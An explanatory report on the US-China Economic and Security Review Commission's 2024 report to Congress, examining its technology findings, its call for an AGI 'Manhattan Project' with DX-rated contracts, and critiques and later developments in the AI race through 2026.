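# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 Annual Report and Its Technology Recommendations

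## What is the 2024 report, and who wrote it?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is the annual report of a bipartisan body that advises the United States Congress on how trade with China affects American security. The Commission released it on November 19, 2024, with 32 recommendations. In the first, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as AI systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It then set a stricter standard, adding that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Much of the report covers China's economy, unsafe consumer goods, the Middle East, Taiwan, and Hong Kong. Technology has one chapter and part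 of another, but it is the subject of five of the ten recommendations that the commissioners judged most important.

### The Commission

Congress created the Commission on October 30, 2000, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001. That same year, it voted to give China ordinary US tariff rates permanently, a status known as permanent normal trade relations (PNTR). Until then, those rates had been subject to a yearly review. As Newsday (2024) recounted, the decision eased China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its supporters hoped that prosperity would lead to political liberalisation.

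Congress created the Commission as the other half of the bargain. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told the Council on Foreign Relations in *China's Campaign to Reshape the Global Order* that Congress had concluded it could not trust the Chinese Communist Party or the executive branch. Senator Robert Byrd, the chief author of the founding provisions, spoke at the first hearing, in June 2001. According to the transcript, the U.S.-China Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Current Trade and Investment Policies* (2001), he wanted to make sure that in opening the door to trade "we do not close our eyes to serious concerns about our national security". (Congress added "Economic and" to the Commission's name in 2003.) Byrd also asked the commissioners to investigate how China was acquiring American technology with military uses, and whether export controls were achieving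 their purpose.

The Commission's legal mandate, which it publishes as its charter, is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on the security implications of trade and economic ties with China. It must submit a report by December 1 each year, in classified and unclassified form, with recommendations for Congress, the president or both. The report must cover eleven subjects, from weapons proliferation to the safety of imported food. The subjects that concern technology are mainly the transfer of advanced technology and research facilities to China, the adequacy of US export control laws, and China's cyber capabilities. The list, which Congress last rewrote in 2014, does not include AI.

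Twelve commissioners share responsibility for the report. The Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate each choose three, after consulting senior members of the committees that handle defence and trade. Each party always holds two of those four posts, so each party's leaders choose six commissioners. Commissioners must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. They serve terms of about two years, which the leaders can renew. They elect their own chair and vice chair, and each has one vote.

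The Commission can hold hearings, take sworn testimony and request information from the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies, but it cannot make law or compel anyone to act on its advice. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission Releases Annual Report to Congress*, a note from MFA, a trade association for investment funds, described the annual report as the Commission's sole responsibility. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, called the Commission generally hardline and said that Congress and the executive branch often do not act on its recommendations.

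Kuiken sees more influence than that. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, he credited the Commission with the idea behind a bill on Chinese biotechnology companies, and counted the screening of American investment in China among ideas that began with the Commission or with members of Congress. Kuiken is a commissioner assessing his own Commission's record, but he does describe the only route open to an advisory body, which is for a member of Congress to take up its proposal and put it in a bill.

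### How the Commission made the 2024 report

Robin Cleveland chaired the Commission in 2024, with Reva Price as vice chair. Cleveland had been a commissioner since 2009, when the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell appointed her. Price had spent more than seventeen years on the staff of Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker. The other ten commissioners were Aaron Friedberg, Kimberly Glas, Carte Goodwin, Jacob Helberg, Michael Kuiken, Leland Miller, Randall Schriver, Cliff Sims, Jonathan Stivers and Michael Wessel.

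In their opening letter to Congress, Cleveland and Price say the report draws on six public hearings, at which the Commission heard 59 expert witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. The hearings covered six topics, each of which became a chapter: emerging technologies, consumer products, China's capacity to keep US forces out of its region, the Middle East, economic strategy, and stockpiling for a conflict.

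Commissioners also received briefings, some of them classified, from executive agencies, intelligence officials, foreign governments and outside experts. Where appropriate, they put material they could not publish in a classified annex. The letter's examples of briefing topics include Hong Kong's security law, Taiwan's new government and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI. A delegation travelled to Japan and Taiwan to hear first-hand views from the region, and met President Lai Ching-te in Taiwan. Commissioners also visited three US military commands, but did not go to mainland China. A group of commissioners went there in July 2026, the first such mission since 2019, according to Wu (2026) in *US party heads to China to examine national security implications*.

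A staff of nineteen supported the commissioners. Its policy analysts worked in two teams, one for economics and trade and one for security and foreign affairs, and no one on the staff had "technology" in their job title. Miller told ChinaTalk that commissioners set the agenda, while staff push back on claims they think the evidence doesn't support. Kuiken recalled asking where the information came from for at least five or ten passages in a first draft, and being amazed at how much the staff had found in open sources.

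The report is current as of October 11, 2024, more than five weeks before its release and before that November's presidential election. All twelve commissioners voted to approve it. That agreement across party lines gives the report some weight in Congress, but they voted on the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each commissioner felt about a particular proposal.

### Where technology sits in it

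The report has four parts and ten chapters, as the Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) web page lists them:

- **Part I, Year in Review:** (1) economics and trade; (2) security and foreign affairs.
- **Part II, Technology and Consumer Product Opportunities and Risks:** (3) competition in emerging technologies; (4) unsafe and unregulated Chinese consumer goods.
- **Part III, Competition and Conflict:** (5) China and the Middle East; (6) economic strategies for levelling the playing field; (7) China's measures for control, mobilisation and resilience; (8) China's counter-intervention capabilities and the role of US allies.
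- **Part IV, Taiwan and Hong Kong:** (9) Taiwan; (10) Hong Kong.

Chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is the main technology chapter and covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries. For each one, the Commission discusses the commercial and military stakes, compares the two countries, and reviews China's policies, investments and military uses. The AI comparison has separate headings for advanced chips, compute and cloud services, models, and data. Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI systems. It matters to the policy argument because it depends on physical chips, and a government can restrict chip sales far more easily than the spread of ideas.

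Chapter 6 covers those restrictions. Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale outright. Some apply to a type of product and others to a buyer, such as an organisation on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Chapter 6 also covers outbound investment controls, which limit Americans' investments in certain foreign technology companies. In Chapter 8, the Commission also asked for a review of technological chokepoints in China's military industry.

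### Thirty-two recommendations, ten of them key

The full list of 32 recommendations follows chapter order. Chapters 1 and 2 have no recommendations, so the list starts with Chapter 3 and the AGI proposal is number one. Chapter 3 has six recommendations and Chapter 6 has ten, together half the total.

The commissioners then picked ten of the 32 recommendations as the most important for Congress. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said at the release that they had chosen these by vote. The ten have their own Roman numerals and no longer follow the order of the chapters. The AGI proposal comes first again, but Cleveland and Price did not say whether the order is a ranking. When Cleveland summarised the technology recommendations that day, she listed export controls, controls on imported information technology, investment reviews and coordination with partners,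 but not the AGI programme.

| Key recommendation to Congress | Chapter | Technology? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI | 3 | Yes |
| II. End the duty exemption for parcels under $800 sold through online marketplaces | 4 | No |
| III. End tax breaks for investment in Chinese companies on the Entity List or on US lists of Chinese military companies | 6 | Partly |
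| IV. Strengthen the design and enforcement of export controls | 6 | Yes |
| V. Require approval for Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the US, and fund American biotechnology | 3 | Yes |
| VI. Restrict or ban imports of Chinese-controlled humanoid robots and remotely serviced energy equipment | 3 | Yes |
| VII. Create an office to oversee American investment in sensitive technologies in China and other countries of concern | 6 | Yes |
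| VIII. Let the consumer safety regulator order recalls when Chinese sellers do not respond | 4 | No |
| IX. Repeal permanent normal trade relations with China | 6 | No |
| X. Order a classified assessment of how well US intelligence could detect Chinese preparations for conflict | 7 | No |

Recommendation III counts only partly as a technology recommendation because the tax change would depend on whether a company is on a list, regardless of what it makes. Three of the six proposals in Chapter 3 are not among the ten key recommendations. They concern internet-connected devices, board seats for China-based investors, and quantum technology.

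The Commission's 2026 report, released on November 18, has 30 recommendations, again with ten marked as key, as Radio Free Asia reported in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

### The February 2024 hearing

Chapter 3 draws on expert consultations, open-source research and one public hearing. The Commission held the hearing, its first of six that year, in a Senate office building on February 1, 2024. The transcript's title page lists seven commissioners, with Cleveland as acting chairman. It does not list Goodwin, Kuiken, Miller, Sims or Stivers, who all voted for the report in the autumn.

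Helberg and Wessel co-chaired the hearing. The Commission's agenda, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists three 90-minute panels with three witnesses each.

The morning began with testimony on the risks of Chinese information technology products in the United States. Nazak Nikakhtar of the law firm Wiley Rein testified alongside Ivan Tsarynny, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Feroot Security, and Jack Corrigan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

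The second panel covered China's efforts to transform its military through AI and quantum technology. One witness, Jacob Stokes, was from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The other two, policy researcher Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and physicist Edward Parker, were from the research organisation RAND.

The afternoon covered commercial uses. Ngor Luong, also of CSET, testified about Chinese AI investment trends, the institutions behind commercial AI development, China's AI rules, and outside pressures such as the Biden administration's 2023 order restricting American investment. CSET published Luong's testimony under the hearing's title. Michelle Rozo, vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and Jeffrey Nadaner of Govini, a defence software company, also testified. The Commission took a written statement from Christoph Hebeisen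 of the security company Lookout.

The hearing was about China's products, military plans and industry. No panel had AGI in its title, and none of the nine witnesses worked for a company developing leading AI models.

In the Commission's transcript, Helberg, one of the co-chairs, argued that the United States needs outright technological dominance because "parity means the West is losing". He reasoned that China has about four times the American population, so if it matched American technology and productivity, it could have four times the economic output and perhaps four times the military. This argument depends on productivity, and a country can match another's best laboratories without matching its output per worker. The Commission noted in Chapter 3 that China still struggles to turn research and patents into economic gains.

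Wessel talked less about overall supremacy than about dependence on Chinese equipment in American networks, Chinese suppliers of medicines and animal-feed ingredients, and Chinese batteries in energy systems. Wessel added that Western capital and technology had often inadvertently helped the Chinese Communist Party. The final list of recommendations reflected Helberg's priorities in its proposal on the race for AGI and Wessel's in its proposals on biotechnology, energy equipment and outbound investment.

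## Who does the report say is ahead in technology?

In Chapter 3, the Commission calls the United States and China "neck-and-neck" in a long-term contest over technology, with the leader depending on the technology. It argues that whichever country secures a lead in the key fields will "tip the balance of power in its favor". On the Commission's own evidence, though, several of the individual contests were not close. The United States led in most of what AI depends on, while China dominated batteries. The figures date from 2024 or earlier.

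### Why the Commission sees a race

The race framing depends on first-mover advantage, the idea that whoever develops a technology first gains a lead that rivals cannot easily erase. The Commission also argued that AI could help an army find targets and make decisions faster than its opponent, and that a quantum computer might break an enemy's encryption. It worried that if China overtook the United States in developing and deploying these technologies, American industries could come to rely on Chinese suppliers, which would give Beijing leverage.

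The evidence on first-mover advantage is mixed. Nvidia still benefits from its early start in AI chips and software. But Sony put the first lithium-ion batteries on sale in 1991, and Chinese companies later took over the market with the help of subsidies and control of mineral processing. The Commission nonetheless repeated the premise in its next annual report, writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will "control the encryption of the digital economy" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025).

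The Commission also saw weaknesses in China's state-directed system, including a shortage of highly skilled workers and inefficient state funding. Government guidance funds, for example, mix state and private money to steer investment into fields such as AI. Ngor Luong, who testified at the February hearing, and two CSET colleagues found that most of these funds fall short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management.

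Yet state support also helped build the world's leading battery industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated state support for electric vehicles and batteries at $230.9 billion or more between 2009 and 2023. State money seems to work best for making a known product cheaply and in huge numbers. A few months later, David Lin (2025) of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology policy group, similarly testified to the Commission that China comes closest to global leadership in sectors that draw on its manufacturing base.

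### Chips and the software that runs them

An AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, from chips through programming software to models and applications. The Commission found that the United States and its partners have a clear advantage at the bottom of the stack. Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of advanced AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. The Commission cited an August 2024 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms were about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips, the kind that perform calculations.

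The main obstacle is equipment. China had no significant domestic supplier of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Its factories can make fairly advanced chips on older imported machines, but many are faulty, which raises the cost of each one that works. The Commission thought China was unlikely to make enough AI chips to meet expected demand unless it solved this problem. But it added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing infrastructure that the commercial market does. A chip shortage might therefore hold back the People's Liberation Army (PLA) much less than it holds back Chinese companies.

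Huawei's claims for its Ascend 910B chip show how hard it is to measure the gap. Wang Tao, a Huawei executive, said the chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when training large language models and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests. CSET researchers compared the 910B with Huawei's earlier 910 and found a smaller improvement than Huawei advertised. They could attribute only 75 percent of the theoretical maximum increase to better hardware. Huawei had also reduced the number of active processing cores, probably because too many chips were faulty or factory capacity was short. The researchers did not directly test Huawei's comparison with the A100. That chip dates from 2020, and by 2024 leading American companies were buying its successor, the H100, in large numbers.

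The Commission warned that policymakers were paying too little attention to software. Nvidia's chips do many calculations at once, and its CUDA software lets programmers use that power. Developers usually build models in a framework, a set of ready-made tools such as PyTorch, and the popular frameworks work best with CUDA. As companies buy more Nvidia chips, more developers learn CUDA and come to depend on those chips. Even a rival with a fast chip therefore has to persuade programmers to rewrite and retest code that already works.

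Huawei is trying to build the same cycle, with its Ascend chips in place of Nvidia's, its CANN software in place of CUDA, and its MindSpore framework in place of PyTorch. In 2024 it was well behind. About four million developers used CUDA, while Huawei claimed 1.8 million for Ascend and CANN as of July 2023. Chinese programmers complained of bugs in CANN. Huawei also claimed that nearly half of China's large language models were trained on its system.

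The Commission took Huawei seriously because of the company's record in phones. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which cut it off from Google's apps and the licensed version of Android. Five years later, Huawei's replacement operating system, which critics had dismissed as a copy of Android, ran on more than 900 million devices. A protected home market helped Huawei survive in phones and could do the same for its Ascend chips.

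### Compute and the cloud

The United States also led in compute, and the Commission credited export controls with helping to preserve that lead. One measure it used was the global cloud market, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent, against roughly 8 percent for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Those shares cover sales of all computing services, so they are only a rough guide to who has the most AI chips. The Chinese companies were expanding fastest in developing countries, especially in Southeast Asia, where in mid-2023 they were well ahead of their American rivals in building data centres.

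China's government was trying to expand and pool its computing power. Under a project called Eastern Data Western Computing, it was moving data centres from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and energy. By June 2024 the state had invested about $6.2 billion in the project, and other investors more than $28.4 billion.

Cloud computing also weakens export controls. A controlled chip can sit in a data centre in a third country, or in the United States itself, while a Chinese customer uses it over the internet. No chip crosses a border, so there may be no export to license. The Commission cited iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company under US restrictions since 2019, which rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips, and a company in Australia that set up a service with H100s, partly to run AI work for Chinese customers.

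No US law gave the government a general power over remote access comparable to its power over exports, but the United States had several partial remedies. Its chip controls applied to Chinese companies abroad, and it could bar Americans from knowingly supporting certain foreign security services. It had also proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers who train large models.

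### Models, open and closed

The Commission said most experts put American models ahead. It cited engineers and industry insiders who told the *New York Times* in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said two months later that they were at least two years behind. By June, however, some analysts thought Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4 had reached a similar level to OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. A Chinese company that matched GPT-4 in mid-2024 was still more than a year behind, because OpenAI had released the model in March 2023.

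The Commission thought censorship might slow China down further. Before releasing a model, a company had to test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that its answers were "safe". It also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Xu Chenggang, a Stanford economist, argued that these restrictions would limit what models could do. That is plausible for questions about politics or history, but it is less clear why the restrictions would hurt a model's mathematics or programming, and the Commission offered no test results showing that they did.

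An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on. The Commission, which called such models "open source", summarized the common arguments for and against them. Supporters say openness speeds up innovation, makes models easier to inspect and stops a few companies from controlling the market. Opponents say closed models are easier to protect against abuse and companies can earn more from them. The Commission also noted that OpenAI was able to cut off Chinese access to its services in July 2024 because its models were closed. Nobody can withdraw an open model in that way, and Chinese companies were already building on American ones. In 2024, the Commission was therefore mostly worried about technology flowing from the United States to China. It noted that the United States had no policy on the difference between open and closed models in this competition, but did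 not recommend one.

### Data and researchers

According to the Commission, each country had different advantages in data. Chinese technology companies had data on more of their users' lives, online and offline, and the state's surveillance cameras had helped Chinese facial-recognition firms. American companies had better-quality data and, because their users live all over the world, more varied data. China was also building a market for data. In 2024 it had 48 active exchanges, managed by local governments, where organisations could buy and sell data.

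American dominance was shrinking faster in talent. The Commission used figures from the think tank MacroPolo on where leading AI researchers worked:

| Group of researchers | United States, 2019 | United States, 2022 | China, 2019 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 percent | 65% | 57% | under 3% | 12% |
| Top 20 percent | 59% | 42% | 11% | 28% |

China had also published more AI papers than the United States, about 575,000 to 359,000, but American papers had received 50 percent more citations. The Commission preferred citations as a measure because of China's problems with plagiarism and fraud.

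### Military AI

The evidence on military AI was the thinnest. The Commission relied heavily on a CSET study of almost 2,000 PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020. Only 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. Of these, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 4 percent each for automatic target recognition and command and control. CSET found that the American military was buying AI for similar purposes.

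The study shows what the PLA was buying, but not how well the systems worked or which military was ahead. It covers eight months of unclassified contracts from before ChatGPT's release, and the Commission warned readers to treat it as a dated snapshot. The Commission also said the PLA has reasons to be cautious about AI, because it has no recent war from which to draw training data and party leaders may not want to hand decisions to a machine.

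### Quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries

The Commission's verdicts on the other technologies varied, even within a single field:

| Technology | Who led in 2024 | Figures cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing and sensing | United States | $1.28 billion in known funding for US quantum start-ups, $44 million for Chinese ones (2022 study) |
| Quantum communications | China | 38.6% of the world's publications, against 12.2% for the US (2019–2023) |
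| Biotechnology | United States in basic research and new drugs; China strong in gene sequencing and contract services | US firms received 62% of global venture funding in 2020, Chinese firms 19%; 79% of 124 US firms surveyed had a contract with a Chinese company |
| Advanced batteries | China | 77% of world production capacity in 2022, against 6% for the US |

The battery figures measure an industry that already exists, so they are the strongest evidence of a lead. Research output is a much weaker guide to who will benefit from quantum technology. Edward Parker, the RAND physicist who testified at the hearing, did not expect quantum computing's most important uses, such as breaking encryption, before 2030.

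Biotechnology rankings also depend on the measure. The Commission cited an Australian ranking that placed China ahead in synthetic biology research, but SCSP's 2025 assessment listed synthetic biology among the fields the United States leads. SCSP agreed with the Commission on who leads in batteries and AI.

### How the AI gap has moved since 2024

The ranking of the two countries has changed less than the gap between their AI models. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compared China with a group of advanced economies built around the G7 across eight layers of technology. They judged the group dominant in chips and cloud services, much as the Commission had, but rated the two sides equal in AI models. They put China ahead in energy, raw materials and connected devices.

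Others disagree about whether China has fully caught up in AI models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In March 2026, the best American model led by 2.7 percent. The index also counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

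The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, found instead that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The two findings disagree about who has led, but not necessarily about the size of the gap, since a few percentage points can take months to make up. Epoch's range also suggests that Tsai's estimate of two years was already too long when Tsai made it.

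The worry about open models has partly reversed. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the same price. Epoch AI calculated that the best open models of 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones. The House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the small gap partly reflects how quickly Chinese companies can copy, and does not show they could take the lead on their own.

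The Commission has also changed its emphasis since 2024, when it paid more attention to surveillance and consumer data. The Commission's *Two Loops* paper (2026) argued that cheap open models help Chinese firms put AI into factories and logistics networks, where it produces data that can improve later models. Controls on advanced chips do little to interrupt that process. In August 2026 the Commission published a paper on data. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, the paper said data from China's factories and industrial robots might give the country an advantage in robot software.

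China still lags in chips, but its companies can now train large models without Nvidia. 정 (2026) reported in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* that China Telecom had trained and run a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, using Huawei's MindSpore framework. The delivery company Meituan trained another on 50,000 Chinese chips. Much of this information comes from Chinese state media and the companies themselves, but it supports the Commission's warning about Huawei's hardware and software.

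It does not show that Huawei has caught up. A Bruegel analysis summarised in 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026) rated Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR below Nvidia's chips and found Huawei's CANN software far less widely used than Nvidia's CUDA. Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

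American policy has also shifted during this period, so it is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved. Washington approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip in December 2025, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. 정 reported that in November 2026 Washington extended its controls to Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, the gap the Commission had described two years earlier.

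Anyone who measures the lag in months also assumes that both countries have the same goal. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want the whole AI stack, from chips to applications, but are not aiming for AGI.

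## What did the call for an AGI "Manhattan Project" ask for, and what supports it?

The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and listed two specific steps. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others", and would fund those contracts. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the government's highest priority for orders.

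The Commission did not specify a budget, a lead agency or a deadline. It also set no safety conditions, such as tests a system must pass before use, and no security conditions to stop a rival from stealing the result. Congress could have added these details in a bill, but the Commission was much more specific about export controls, where it proposed a 30-day deadline for telling Congress about certain licences and named five departments for a new task force.

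The Commission's definition of AGI includes two standards, matching people and surpassing the best of them. Officials would have to choose one before they could say what the programme was buying or when it had succeeded.

### Contracts instead of a government laboratory

The US Army ran the wartime Manhattan Project. The government owned the main sites and paid companies such as DuPont to build and operate plants there. The product was a weapon that only the government would own.

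The Commission proposed paying companies that already led the field. It did not say whether the government would own the resulting models, control them or only buy access to them.

Multiyear contracts matter because Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, and agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided. With multiyear authority, an agency can commit to purchases over several years, so a company can borrow money and start building a data centre knowing it will have a customer when the building opens. The Pentagon already buys some submarines and aircraft this way.

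The Commission did not show that a shortage of money was holding American companies back. By its own figures, American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, compared with $154 billion by Chinese firms. It also noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips.

### How a DX rating works

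The Defense Priorities and Allocations System determines which orders a supplier must fill first. The Commerce Department runs it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most orders in the system carry a DO rating. A few programmes carry the higher DX rating, which the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve. In 2007, for example, the Pentagon gave a DX rating to mine-resistant vehicles for troops in Iraq.

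A DX order works like this:

1. The government places an order for an approved programme and marks it with the rating and a delivery date.
2. The supplier has ten working days to accept or reject it. It must normally accept, unless the order would interfere with DX orders it has already taken.
3. The supplier puts the same rating on the orders it places for parts, so the priority passes from a server maker to a chip company and on to that company's own suppliers.
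4. If a supplier cannot fill every order on time, DX orders come before DO orders, and DO orders come before unrated ones.

The customer still pays for the goods, and the supplier may not charge more because an order is rated.

Suppose an American chip supplier can deliver 1,000 chips in June. A cloud company has placed an unrated order for 700, and a radar manufacturer has placed a DO order for 500. The AGI programme then orders 400. All three orders are due on June 30, and the supplier fills unrated orders first come, first served.

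| Customer | AGI order of 400, unrated | AGI order of 400, DX | AGI order of 800, DX |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI programme | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| Radar manufacturer (DO) | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Cloud company (unrated) | 500 | 100 | 0 |

The supplier delivers 1,000 chips in every case. With the rating, the AGI programme gets its chips first and other customers wait longer. A large enough DX order also delays military equipment.

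The Commission's phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover far more than one programme's orders. If the cloud company's order also had a DX rating, the two DX orders would total 1,100 chips. When orders have the same rating and delivery date, the supplier gives precedence to the one it received first, so the cloud company would get 700 chips, the AGI programme 300, and the radar manufacturer none. The AGI programme would get fewer chips than when it alone had the rating.

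The DX rating is also limited because the rules bind suppliers in the United States, and TSMC made most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. An American chip designer would have to put a DX order first but could not use American law to make a Taiwanese factory do the same. The rating would probably have been more useful for products made in American factories, such as electrical and cooling equipment for data centres.

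### The evidence that China is racing

On the day the Commission released its report, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. If true, that was the most important fact behind the proposal. But the Commission used the term AGI only in the recommendation at the front of Chapter 3. The chapter's 26-page AI section covers chips, cloud services, language models, data, military uses and robots, and doesn't discuss AGI. The Commission gave no estimate of when AGI might arrive or what building it would take.

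The closest evidence in that section is about AI in general. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Premier Li Qiang later announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy. These plans show that China had large ambitions in AI, but a government can want better factories, surveillance and chatbots without a programme to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

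In an opening statement at the February 2024 hearing, Helberg came closer to the idea of AGI, describing AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, from finding a software weakness to spotting tanks in a satellite image. The description explains why a commissioner might want such a system, but it is not evidence about what China was building.

Congress had heard a more direct argument before the Commission wrote its report. In September 2023, William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, testified to a House subcommittee about China's progress toward AGI, a subject he called both fascinating and terrifying (Hannas, 2023, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*). Some specialists therefore took a Chinese AGI effort seriously, and the Commission could have set out their evidence, and the evidence against it, before calling for a race to AGI.

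The AI section also contains basic mistakes. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a model called GPT-3.5). It called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text", which garbles what they do. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the technology well checked the draft closely, which is worrying because the report's first recommendation concerns that technology. The Commission could still be right that AGI would matter enormously.

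### The best case for the programme

Helberg, quoted by Tong, argued that the global balance of power has often shifted when some countries were "first to exploit" fast-moving technology. If AGI would bring such a change, and its first owner could keep the advantage, then coming second might be very damaging. The United States would then not need proof of a Chinese AGI programme to act, because by the time it had proof it might be too late.

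China's history gives this argument some support. The Commission described how China developed an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort, Project 596. It credited later state research programmes with helping to produce a supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. A government with that record could start an AGI programme quickly, and might not announce it.

Government can also remove some obstacles that private money cannot. Helberg told Reuters that energy was a major bottleneck in training large models, and suggested faster data centre permits as one way for government and companies to work together. Faster permitting is a practical idea, but it was not one of the two steps in the recommendation.

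Security is perhaps a stronger reason for government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. If so, China could quickly take over a lead held by private American companies. The Commission did not make this argument for its programme. A programme that built AGI faster without better security would make the problem worse.

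The historical argument supports a programme to spread AI through the economy at least as well as it supports a race to build one system. Helberg spoke of the first country to *exploit* a technology, which may not be the one that invents it, as China's success in batteries shows.

### Apollo as an alternative

Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, agreed with the Commission that American leadership in AGI was vital. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argued that the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, was a better model than the Manhattan Project.

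Chessen and Martell estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, equal to roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was a public civilian program that produced technology with many uses. They expected AGI to be useful across the whole economy, and called it dangerous to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would win a contest just by existing.

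They also worried that a secret AGI project could make the public distrust AI and slow its adoption, as happened with nuclear power. Nuclear power has caused very few deaths in the United States, they argued, but people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They added that a race to build huge data centres and power stations might favour China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

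Their alternative would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices have long helped farmers adopt new methods. It would also pay for safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, a national data system, more electricity, and diplomacy with China.

Part of this criticism is about the name. The Commission did not ask for secrecy or military control, and it asked the Pentagon only to issue the DX rating. But it did not rule out secrecy or military control either, because it named no lead agency and set no rules on openness. Apollo was also part of a race, against the Soviet Union, so that name would not necessarily reassure Beijing. And Chessen and Martell's programme has so many aims that it could spend $100 billion a year without achieving any of them well. Still, they explained what it would do for the country, which the Commission had barely begun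 to do for its own programme.

### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, which is close to the stricter half of the Commission's definition of AGI. The three argued that a Manhattan Project would work only if rivals accepted permanent inferiority or worse (Fortune, 2025). They expected rivals to act first, and thought the push "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". Those countermeasures could range from cyberattacks on a project to strikes on its data centres.

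A supporter of the programme could reply that China would have the same reason to attack if a private American company were close to superintelligence, and that sabotage requires good information about how close a rival is. Both points have some force, but a government programme openly presented as a race leaves no doubt about its purpose. It may also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it an easier target.

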